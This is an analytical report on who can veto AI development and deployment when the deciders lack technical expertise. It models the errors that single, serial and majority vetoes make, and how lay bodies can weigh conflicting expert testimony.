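# Veto powers of non-technical bodies over AI development and deployment

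## What a non-technical veto is and who holds one

Judges, ministers, town councillors, members of licensing boards and religious leaders sometimes have the power to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Very few of them could run the tests that show what the system can do, or check a developer's estimate of the harm it might cause. This report examines what happens when people without that expertise can block a system.

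According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026. It relies largely on internal and external auditors. Advocates of regulation want rules that bind the companies, and Democrats will have a chance to write some when they take control of Congress in 2027. Whoever gets binding power to stop an AI system, whether a cabinet secretary, a judge or Congress, will probably not be an AI specialist.

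### Terms

A *veto* is the power to stop a project, or to keep it stopped, regardless of what other bodies have decided. A committee that can only publish a critical report can influence a project but cannot veto it. A *non-technical body*, or *lay body*, is one whose deciding members hold their seats for reasons other than technical knowledge of the subject they decide on, even if experts advise them. A court is a lay body even if it hears from computer scientists before it rules, and a panel of heart surgeons is a lay body when it rules on a language model.

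Vetoes come in several legal forms. A *prior approval* requirement, or *licence* requirement, bars a project from proceeding until a body permits it. A *stop order* halts a project that the law allowed to proceed by default. A *pause* halts a class of projects for a set time or until a stated condition is met. An *injunction* is a court's order to do or stop doing something, which judges often issue before their final decision in the case.

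The *default* is what happens if the body does nothing. If a licensing body never decides on an application, the project is in effect blocked, but if a minister never issues a stop order, the project goes ahead. These powers are therefore nearly opposite for a body that finds the subject hard and acts slowly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions both designs in a single clause: a regulator who learns that a model exceeds a risk limit might have a right to veto the company's decision, or the company might need the regulator's permission to go ahead.

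Such a body can make a *false approval*, letting through a project that turns out to be harmful, or a *false block*, stopping one that would have been safe and useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lead to useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

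A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places stricter duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In recent US bills, *catastrophic risk* means a risk of death or injury to many people, with a threshold such as 50, or of very large damage, with a threshold such as $1 billion.

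### Who measures, who advises and who decides

People who call for "expert oversight" of AI tend to conflate three jobs. The first is measuring what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, the second is recommending what to do based on those measurements, and the third is making the decision, which is the only step with legal force.

Different people can do these jobs. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested those safeguards. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.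 However good the testing was, this was a lay decision, because a commerce secretary is not chosen for knowing how language models work.

A non-technical body remains non-technical even when it has extensive technical advice. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using AI in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation or domestic intelligence. The paper concedes that a gridlocked and unpopular Congress would have to form views on complex technical matters. To help with this, it proposes a new congressional office with a permanent staff of technologists, some working for the majority party, some for the minority and some for both. The office would help members cast better-informed votes, but Congress would still be a non-technical body because its members would make the decisions.

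A body that must be consulted holds a veto only if its consent is also required. A bill now in committee would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of a powerful AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Those consulted could object to the order but could not block it.

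The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June divides the work differently. An independent evaluator would examine a developer's models and publish its own view of the risk. A government agency would check whether the evaluation was adequate and whether the evaluator or the developer had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under one option, the agency could then act only by suing, and a judge would order the remedy. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The evaluator would then make the technical judgement, and the judge would decide only whether a listed violation had occurred. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has an interest in limiting the agency's discretion, but the design shows that a lay decision-maker need not be the person who estimates the risk.

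The arrangement works only if the measurements reach the people who decide. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted reports that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If the reports are right, judges, legislators and councils no longer have access to those evaluations, though ministers still do.

### How likely is the harm, and how much is acceptable?

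A decision to stop a project has a factual part (how likely the harm is and how bad it would be) and a value part (how much harm is acceptable, and to whom). Risk managers treat the two as separate steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, places the decision to accept a risk after the analysis of that risk.

Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, regards a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year, and as broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose engineers estimate the risk from a particular plant at one in 50,000. That estimate is factual, but it doesn't determine whether the neighbours should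 accept the risk or how large a cost is grossly disproportionate.

Regulators set very different risk limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. Some of this 100,000-fold gap must come from differences between the regulated activities, such as transporting chemicals by lorry and operating a tunnel, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

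AI companies mostly do not state how much harm they consider tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that they rely on capability thresholds, which describe an ability (help with a cyberattack, say) at which a model needs extra safeguards. Any such threshold implies a view of how much harm is tolerable, but the reader has to guess it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level but did not specify that level or define "severe harm". People inside the companies are therefore already making the value judgement, largely out of public view.

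The main argument for lay deciders is that skill in machine learning gives nobody special authority over how much danger other people should bear. The people who bear it, or representatives who answer to them, have a better claim to decide. Koessler and colleagues accordingly call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk limits, and the LawAI proposal rests on the consent of the people's representatives.

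I think — or rather, a careful defender of the argument should admit — that it supports accountability and not ignorance.

A nuclear regulator staffed by engineers can be legitimate if an elected government appoints it and can overrule it. Legitimacy also varies widely among lay bodies. A town council answers to its residents, not to patients elsewhere who might benefit from a system running in the town. A religious authority can speak for its members but hardly anyone else.

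The main argument against lay deciders is that they will get the facts wrong. A body that overestimates a risk tenfold will block the wrong projects even if its values are sound. There is little direct evidence of such errors about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer before the event was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. This comparison cannot show that lay people in general overestimate the risk, because the audience chose to attend, the questions were worded differently, and AI advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys.

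Specialists also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In the same survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. Reading the research may make people more worried, or worried people may just be more likely to read it. Either way, a board of AI specialists would not settle the largest factual questions through expertise alone. The argument from error is much stronger on narrow questions, such as whether a given safeguard works, which a competent tester can answer but a councillor cannot.

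The two parts also mix in practice. Before estimating the extra risk from a new model, somebody has to choose whether to compare it with a world without AI or a world in which rival companies have released similar models. Koessler and colleagues point out that the second choice could let every company behave recklessly on the grounds that its competitors will. A lay body that relies on a single risk estimate from its advisers therefore also accepts some of their value judgements.

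### Where a veto can apply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages in the development of a frontier model. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from the data. In post-training, developers refine the model, alternating between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications. They then combine it with other software, such as filters for harmful requests, deploy the finished system, and continue to monitor and update it. A veto can apply before any of these stages, when a company seeks permission to build the data centre. It can also apply to the data, if a court finds that the developer had no right to use them. At the start of pre-training there is no model to test, so a licence or a pause has to be based on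 the planned amount of computation, which a developer can forecast but is a very imperfect guide to risk. Test results offer a better basis for a decision before deployment, although they do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the world.

A developer can deploy a system by using it internally or by offering it to customers. A veto over public release does not cover internal use, which outsiders know much less about. After release, a body can still order the developer to restrict access, as long as the model runs on servers the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download, the body cannot recall them.

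### The bodies that hold a veto

The table sets out the usual position of each kind of body. The details vary by country and by statute.

| Body | Source of power | What it can stop | Default | How the decision can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Constitutions and statutes, once somebody brings a case | Training on disputed data, a release or a particular use; also another official's order | The project proceeds until a judge orders otherwise | An appeal; the judge lifts or narrows the order; new legislation |
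| Ministers | Statutes that delegate power, such as the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Release or access, especially for foreigners; the government's own use | The project usually proceeds until the minister acts | The minister withdraws the order; a court sets it aside; the legislature changes the statute |
| Local councils | Planning and permitting powers under state or national law | A building, such as a data center | A building that needs a permit does not proceed without one | A later vote; an appeal; a higher level of government overrides the council |
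| Licensing boards | A statute that makes a licence compulsory | Whatever the licence covers, usually a particular use; training or release only if the statute extends that far | The project does not proceed | A new application; an appeal to a court; a change in the statute |
| Religious authorities | Members' acceptance; control of schools or hospitals; state law in some countries | A particular use, by members or in the authority's own institutions | The use proceeds until the authority objects | The authority revises its ruling; members disregard it; the state withdraws any legal backing |

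The defaults are less fixed than a table makes them look. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Lutnick's letter as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could have access. With that requirement, a minister changed the default from allowing access unless the government objected to refusing it unless the government agreed.

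Courts can also remove a block that another lay body has imposed, and their reasons need not depend on how safe the AI system is. AP's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon from branding AI firm Anthropic* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and against Trump's directive that federal agencies stop using its chatbot. She said her ruling was not about the policy debate over military AI, and she did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, a later ruling held that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech.

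Local vetoes have become common, and voters sometimes exercise them directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in the November elections. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, puts the number at about 33 of roughly 45 on the ballot, and says voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These voters were deciding about buildings in their own communities, a subject on which they are not obviously the less informed party.

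Religious authorities have the weakest legal position in most countries, and they often act as advisers. A group of Catholic theologians, for example, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case before Judge Lin. They could try to persuade her, but she held the power to block the Pentagon's order.

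## How a veto changes the errors that are made

### The blocking threshold

Take one body and one project. The body thinks the project is harmful with probability p. Letting a harmful project through causes a loss L, and blocking a safe one forfeits a benefit B. Approval then has an expected cost of pL, while a block has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is the better choice when pL exceeds (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

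p > B / (B + L)

If a harmful project would cause a loss equal to the benefit of a safe one, the body should block only projects that are more likely to be harmful than safe. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, it should block any project with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence to require for a new medicine.

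When a body correctly applies a 1 percent threshold, the projects it blocks will usually be safe. Suppose it blocks 50 projects, each with a 2 percent chance of being harmful. On average, 49 would have been safe, with a combined benefit of 49, and one would have done harm of 99. The blocks prevent more harm than the benefit they give up, but a critic who counts only how often the body was wrong will think it performed terribly.

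Estimating p is a factual question, while setting B and L involves value judgments. Two bodies can therefore accept the same 2 percent estimate and disagree about approval without either making a mistake. If one puts the loss at 20 times the benefit, its threshold is about 4.8 percent and it should approve. If the other puts the loss at 99 times the benefit, its threshold is 1 percent and it should block.

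A mistake in estimating p matters only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, a body that mistakes a 5 percent risk for a 50 percent risk is still right to block the project, but one that mistakes a 0.5 percent risk for a 5 percent risk blocks a project it should have allowed. Lay bodies therefore need to know only whether a project's risk is above or below the threshold. That is hard when the potential loss is catastrophic, because the threshold may then be one in 10,000 or lower, and few people can tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

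### A veto that does no sorting

Suppose that 95 of 100 projects are safe and 5 are harmful, and that a body objects to projects for reasons unrelated to danger, such as never having heard of the company. If it blocks a tenth of the projects, it stops on average 9.5 safe ones and 0.5 harmful ones. Of the 90 that go ahead, an average of 4.5 are harmful, which is still 5 percent. The veto reduces harm by a tenth, but only because it blocks a tenth of all projects.

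Blocking projects at random can still be better than approving them all. Suppose five of 100 projects are harmful, each safe project brings a benefit of 1, and each harmful one causes a loss of 99. If forgone benefits count as losses, the total loss is 495 when the body approves everything, 455 on average when it blocks a random tenth, and only 95 when it blocks everything. If just one project in 200 were harmful, random blocks would increase the total loss, and the body should approve everything. A body that cannot tell dangerous projects from safe ones therefore has no good use for case-by-case discretion. It should block the whole class or none of it, depending on how common and how severe the harm is.

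Suppose instead that the body has some information and approves 90 percent of safe projects and 20 percent of harmful ones. It now blocks 9.5 safe projects and lets 1 harmful one through. A project it rejects has about a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and a project it approves has a 1.2 percent chance. That is still above the 1 percent threshold that applies when the loss is 99 times the benefit, so one approval from this body isn't enough to justify going ahead.

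### Several vetoes in a row

Adding another body is the obvious remedy for errors. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging fallible judges. In a hierarchy, the judges act in series, so a project must pass one bureau and then another. In a polyarchy, they act in parallel, so if one firm rejects a project, another can still take it up.

If each screen approves a given project with probability q, the hierarchy approves it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability 2q − q². The difference, 2q(1 − q), is never negative. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so it makes fewer false blocks and more false approvals than the hierarchy.

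Separate vetoes form a hierarchy in this sense even if no body ranks above another. Sah and Stiglitz point out that, if there are no coordination costs, requiring every body to approve a project gives the same results as letting it proceed unless some body vetoes it. This equivalence assumes that every body reaches a verdict on every project. If some bodies are slow or silent and none vetoes, the project waits under the first system and proceeds under the second.

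The table shows the results of the calculation for the 100 projects. Each body again approves 90 percent of safe projects and 20 percent of harmful ones, and the bodies judge independently. The last two columns show the total loss from both kinds of error, with the benefit of a safe project set at 1.

| Vetoes | Safe projects blocked | Harmful projects let through | Total loss if L = 5 | Total loss if L = 99 |
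|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 495 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1 | 14.5 | 108.5 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 0.04 | 25.9 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 32.7 | 0.008 | 32.7 | 33.5 |

Each extra veto stops fewer harmful projects than the one before, because fewer are left to stop, but it blocks safe ones at nearly the same rate. A first veto is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 2.4 times the benefit. A second requires a ratio of about 10.7, a third about 48, and a fourth more than 216. So even for very dangerous technologies, adding another veto eventually does more harm than good.

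Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, which accepts a project only if both bodies approve it, with a polyarchy, which accepts it if either does. The results differ only when the bodies disagree. In this example they would disagree about 17.1 safe projects and 1.6 harmful ones, so such a project has a nearly 9 percent chance of being harmful. Both approvals should be required only if that chance is above the blocking threshold.

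Sometimes a project needs approval from only one of several bodies with vetoes, rather than from all of them in series. A developer that one town turns away can apply to build its data center in the next, so the towns work as a polyarchy. If two towns judge projects as the bodies in the table do, less than one safe project fails to find a site, but 1.8 harmful ones get built, compared with 1 if a single town decided for everybody. A developer that a national licensing board turns away can only apply again in another country.

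The table also holds each body's standards fixed, which is optimistic. When Sah and Stiglitz let bureaus and firms choose their own standards, each bureau in a hierarchy sets a lower standard than a firm in a polyarchy, because the bureau knows that another bureau will also check the project. In their model, this is the best policy for the hierarchy as a whole, but it means a second veto adds less than one might expect. Suppose two bodies each relax their standards until they approve 95 percent of safe projects and 40 percent of harmful ones. Together they block 9.3 safe projects and let 0.8 harmful ones through, which is almost the same as one strict body acting alone.

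Adjustable standards can reverse the ranking. With fixed standards, a hierarchy does relatively better as bad projects become more common. But in an example from Sah and Stiglitz where gains and losses are equal and standards adjust, the polyarchy does better when bad projects outnumber good ones. The prevalence of bad proposals is therefore not enough to justify vetoes in series, because the case for them depends on the size of the loss and on how the bodies behave.

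### Shared advice and majority votes

The gains in the table come from the bodies judging independently. Suppose instead that none of them can judge the projects, so they all follow the same adviser, who recommends 90 percent of the safe projects and 20 percent of the harmful ones. The bodies will then always agree, so two, three or ten vetoes will all block 9.5 safe projects and let 1 harmful one through.

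Partial reliance on a shared adviser is worse in one respect. Suppose the bodies adopt the adviser's report on half of the projects and judge the other half independently. However many vetoes there are, at least 0.5 harmful projects get through on average, because all the bodies repeat the adviser's misses. Each added veto still increases the number of false blocks, which approaches 52 of the 95 safe projects.

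If a minister, a judge and a legislature all read the same evaluation of a frontier model, together they provide only one check on the facts, though they may provide three separate checks on whether the risk is acceptable. An adviser with a stake in the outcome may slant that evaluation, and then all three make the same mistake.

If three of the bodies in the table decide by majority vote instead of holding separate vetoes, they block 2.7 safe projects and let 0.5 harmful ones through, which is better than a single body on both counts. Adding separate vetoes lets fewer harmful projects through but blocks more safe ones. When the loss from a harmful project is 99 times the benefit of a safe one, three vetoes still produce a lower total loss than the majority vote (29.7 against 54.1), because they are much less likely to let a harmful project through. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*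 (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) accordingly treats the level of consensus a committee requires as something to optimise.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, describes the advantage of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent. Then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a group of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 percent.

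Real bodies rarely meet these conditions. Secret ballots stop members from copying one another, but they do not make the votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. Members who hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts or sit in the same noisy room will tend to be right or wrong on the same questions.

Members must also be competent at judging harmful projects, not just projects overall. If 95 projects in 100 are safe, a councillor who calls every project safe is right 95 percent of the time but never catches a harmful one. A useful guarantee therefore requires each member to be right more often than not about the harmful projects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between competence and independence that is difficult to escape. To treat votes as independent, we have to hold fixed whatever the voters share, such as a test report. But some reports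 are misleading, and most voters given a misleading report will probably be wrong. Adding more voters then makes a wrong majority decision more likely. The encyclopedia rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible, but suggests that better premises could support the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a safeguard stops a certain attack. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to how much noise a town should tolerate from a data center, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a large council to a small one on that question.

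### Veto players and the status quo

The bodies discussed so far rule on projects, but other vetoes apply to changes in the law, including laws that create or abolish vetoes over projects. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. He argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player agree more with each other. Adding a veto player who wants exactly what an existing one wants makes no difference, much as a second body adds nothing when it relies on the first body's adviser.

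Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the effect of having many veto players "policy stability" and declines to say whether it is good. People will want many veto players if they like the status quo and few if they dislike it. In his example, multiple veto players keep government deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

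The same legislature can protect AI developers or obstruct them, depending on the law already in force. If the law lets companies train and release models by default, each additional veto player makes a licensing law or a pause harder to pass. Once such a law is in force, the same players make it harder to repeal. In the United States, a bill ordinarily needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so the Democrats' control of Congress in 2027 will not by itself be enough to enact binding rules. A pause that expires after a year gives its opponents the advantage, because it continues only if all the veto players agree to renew it.

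Tsebelis also expects judges and bureaucrats to be more active and more independent where legislators cannot easily change the law. The recent American order on Claude Fable 5 and injunction against the Pentagon fit this expectation, since both came while advocates of binding AI rules were still waiting for Congress to act. Two episodes in one country are weak evidence for a general theory, but they suggest that when a legislature is gridlocked, other lay bodies exercise vetoes over AI instead.

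### When many bodies can each say no

Vetoes can also stop good projects when nobody has misjudged anything. Heller, in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, describes how a resource may go to waste when too many people own it and each can block the others. This is the reverse of overfishing, in which too many people may use a resource and tend to overuse it. In Heller's best-known case of such waste, shops in 1990s Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street outside, because anyone who wanted to use a building needed the consent of several agents.

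*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) turned the idea into a formal model of a car park next to a village, with free parking a mile away. The nearby spaces become less valuable as more cars use them. One person sells green permits, another sells red permits, and a driver needs both. Each seller sets the price that maximizes her own revenue, given the other's price. A seller who raises her price keeps the whole increase on every permit she still sells, but she also puts off some drivers who would have paid the other seller, and she ignores that loss.

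Suppose the car park loses its whole advantage over free parking once 120 cars use it. A single owner would admit 60 cars, which yields the most revenue. With two permit sellers, 40 cars would park there, with three sellers 30, and with nine sellers only 12. In general, n sellers would admit 120/(n + 1) cars. The sellers' combined revenue would also fall, by a ninth with two sellers and by almost two thirds with nine.

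When a data center needs consent from a council, a water authority and a power company, each might ask for something the developer could afford, such as a new road or a contribution to the grid, but the combined demands might make the project too expensive to build.

Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that their model has clear limits, since officials who issue permits may have no interest in revenue and the law may let them refuse only for cause. They also accept that environmental authorities with a right to block have prevented some harmful developments along with the valuable ones. The model fits courts particularly poorly because a judge cannot sell an injunction. Officials without a financial motive are not necessarily easier to deal with, however, because a zealot, as Buchanan and Yoon note, may be indifferent to any compensation.

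Well-meaning people can produce a similar result by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each acts if her own estimate of the action's value is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If each has a probability e of wrongly thinking a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. In the paper's numerical example, where the action has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person would act wrongly 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 58 percent of the time.

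The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member can block a project. If a project has a true value of +1 and five bodies each hold a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58 percent, and the most pessimistic body decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, but they acknowledge that national interest explains some of those vetoes.

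When many companies can build a dangerous model, the least worried one may release it. Vetoes can cause the opposite error, because the most worried of many bodies with a veto may block a beneficial model. Giving more bodies a veto reduces the first risk only if the vetoes bind the least worried company.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a remedy that requires less of institutions than a vote. Each body with a veto should consider what it would believe if it knew that all the others had approved, because its veto matters only in that case. In their model, where good and bad projects are equally likely, a person who can act alone should do so only if her estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two such people, or 1 when there are four. By symmetry, a body that can block alone should do so only if its estimate is below −0.54 when there are two such bodies, or −1 when there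 are four. Sah and Stiglitz's bureaus relax their standards for a similar reason. The remedy fails if the other bodies all relied on the same adviser, because their approvals are then not separate pieces of evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now consider progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would gladly have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that other forces, such as deference to authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse happened to help. I find that a fair answer, but it can also support the case against a veto.

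Extra vetoes may correct a bias toward release in an industry under strong commercial pressure, but they would worsen a bias toward caution in a field where hospitals or schools are already slow to adopt anything new.

### The value of waiting

A body that can order a pause can learn more before deciding whether to approve a project or block it for good. Economists call the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may contain valuable genetic material. Clearing it can't be undone, while keeping it for now leaves both options open. Someone who wants to clear it immediately must therefore show that clearing is better than waiting, which is harder than showing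 that clearing is better than keeping the forest for ever.

A pause is worthwhile when the expected gain from what the body will learn exceeds the loss from delay. Suppose a project has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, with a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 99 if it is harmful. The risk is below the threshold, so a body that had to decide today should approve the project, which has an expected value of 0.50. Now suppose a pause allows time for a test that 90 percent of safe projects and 20 percent of harmful ones would pass. If the body approves the project only if it passes, the expected value rises to 0.80. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 0.30, just under a third of the benefit of a safe project.

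If the chance of harm rises to 5 percent, a body deciding today should block the project. A project that passed the test would still have a 1.2 percent chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold, so the body should block it whatever the result, and waiting for this test alone gains nothing. Two independent tests of the same quality would be worth 0.57, because a project that passed both would be safe enough to approve. Information has value only if it could change the decision, so a body that orders a pause should be able to say which result would lead it to approve.

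Time alone may not supply that information. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in their original argument for waiting, assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption is only partly true of AI. Researchers can improve their tests during a pause, but some evidence about how people use or misuse a system comes only from releasing it. A pause that stops limited trials as well as full release may therefore prevent some of the learning that was meant to justify the pause.

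Irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose a developer could limit the loss from a harmful model to 9 instead of 99 by withdrawing it from its servers when evidence of harm appears. The probability of harm needed to justify a veto would then rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, but it would stay at 1 percent for published weights, which nobody can recall. A body could therefore reasonably allow access through the developer's servers and block publication of the weights, even if it thought the model equally likely to be harmful in both cases.

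Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait for better science may also be irreversible. If a body paused a medical AI system that works, some patients would die who would otherwise have lived. The possibility of irreversible harm from a system is therefore not enough to justify a pause. The body also has to consider what would be permanently lost during the delay, and how likely it is to learn anything that would change its decision.

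## How a body without expertise judges evidence

A body needs an estimate of a risk before it can compare that risk with its blocking threshold. Ministers and councillors usually get the estimate from experts, who often disagree. If one expert testifies that a model's safeguards hold up and another that a determined teenager could get round them, a minister cannot run the test that would settle the matter.

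### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson can have good reasons to trust one expert more than another while remaining a layperson. He calls much of what experts say *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson cannot establish whether it is true. She also cannot tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman lists five things that might help her: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five lose some value when most of the people who understand a system work for the company that built it, but some lose much more than others.

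A layperson who cannot follow an argument may still notice who is winning it. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never answers hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. In a dispute over an unreleased AI model, an outside researcher who cannot run the model will leave many of the company's claims unanswered, even if she is the better scientist. A debate between the two is informative only if both could examine the same system.

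Counting the experts on each side is more treacherous. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, however reliable he is. More generally, suppose one expert says that a project is safe and a second agrees. The second opinion is extra evidence of safety only if

P(second agrees | first says safe, project is safe) > P(second agrees | first says safe, project is harmful)

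If an expert is as accurate as the bodies in the earlier example of 100 projects, a project that receives the expert's favourable report has a 1.2 percent chance of causing harm. If a second, equally accurate and independent expert agrees, the chance falls to about 0.26 percent, below a 1 percent blocking threshold. But if the second expert endorses 80 percent of the projects that the first one likes, whether they are safe or harmful, the chance stays at 1.2 percent.

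Goldman counts a scientist's agreement with a colleague as further evidence if the scientist has read the colleague's reasons, looked for objections and could have rejected the conclusion, so the two need not be completely independent. Engineers at rival AI companies may meet this standard, because they have a motive to find faults in each other's models. But they tend to use the same benchmarks, and they all benefit if the public thinks the industry is safe. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest. A research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, and this could apply to people who study AI catastrophes as much as to people who build AI products.

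Credentials have a similar limitation. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the findings those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that a witness can read a safety evaluation, but it is no evidence of whom she hopes to work for.

Interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. Some of the gap could exist because companies chose to study drugs they already expected to do well. Still, a lay body should discount a favourable report from a source that hardly ever issues an unfavourable one. When all the witnesses share an interest, knowing about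 it does not help the body choose between them, but it does make a statement against that interest more credible. A company engineer who warns that her employer's model is dangerous deserves more attention than one who says it is fine. However, a company may gain from talk of danger if the resulting regulation would burden its smaller rivals more.

Of the evidence a lay body can use, track records hold up best. Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people do not, and a layperson can establish this without learning any astronomy. A lay body could ask a developer to predict, before release, whether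 outsiders will get round a safeguard within three months, and then check the prediction when the three months are over.

Goldman concedes that a juror cannot go and collect the witnesses' past predictions. A licensing board that sits for years could keep such records, which gives it an advantage over a court that hears one AI case in a decade. Neither can build a record for events that have not happened. Being right about twenty chatbot filters shows little about an expert's ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

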